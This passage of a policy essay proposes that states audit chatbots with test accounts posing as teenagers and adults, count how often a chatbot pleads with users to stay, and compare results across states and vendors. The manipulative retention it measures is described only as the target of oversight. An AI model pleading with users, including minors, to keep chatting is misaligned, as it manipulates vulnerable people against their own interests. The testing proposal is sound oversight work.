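States could learn more by testing chatbots themselves. Investigators could open accounts as 15-year-olds and as adults, use them for several weeks, and record how often the chatbot pleads with them to stay. They could then estimate the effect of New York's law by comparing how that frequency changes there and in a state without such a law. If a vendor changes its product nationwide, investigators would have to use another country for comparison.

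States should report results separately for large assistants, small companion apps and foreign vendors, and weight them by minutes of use. If violations fell at OpenAI and Google but teenagers moved to apps that broke the law, an average across vendors could look good while the typical teenager was no safer. States should also publish how many violations they found, how many they penalized, and how much the vendors paid, because a year without penalties would be good news only if tests found few violations.
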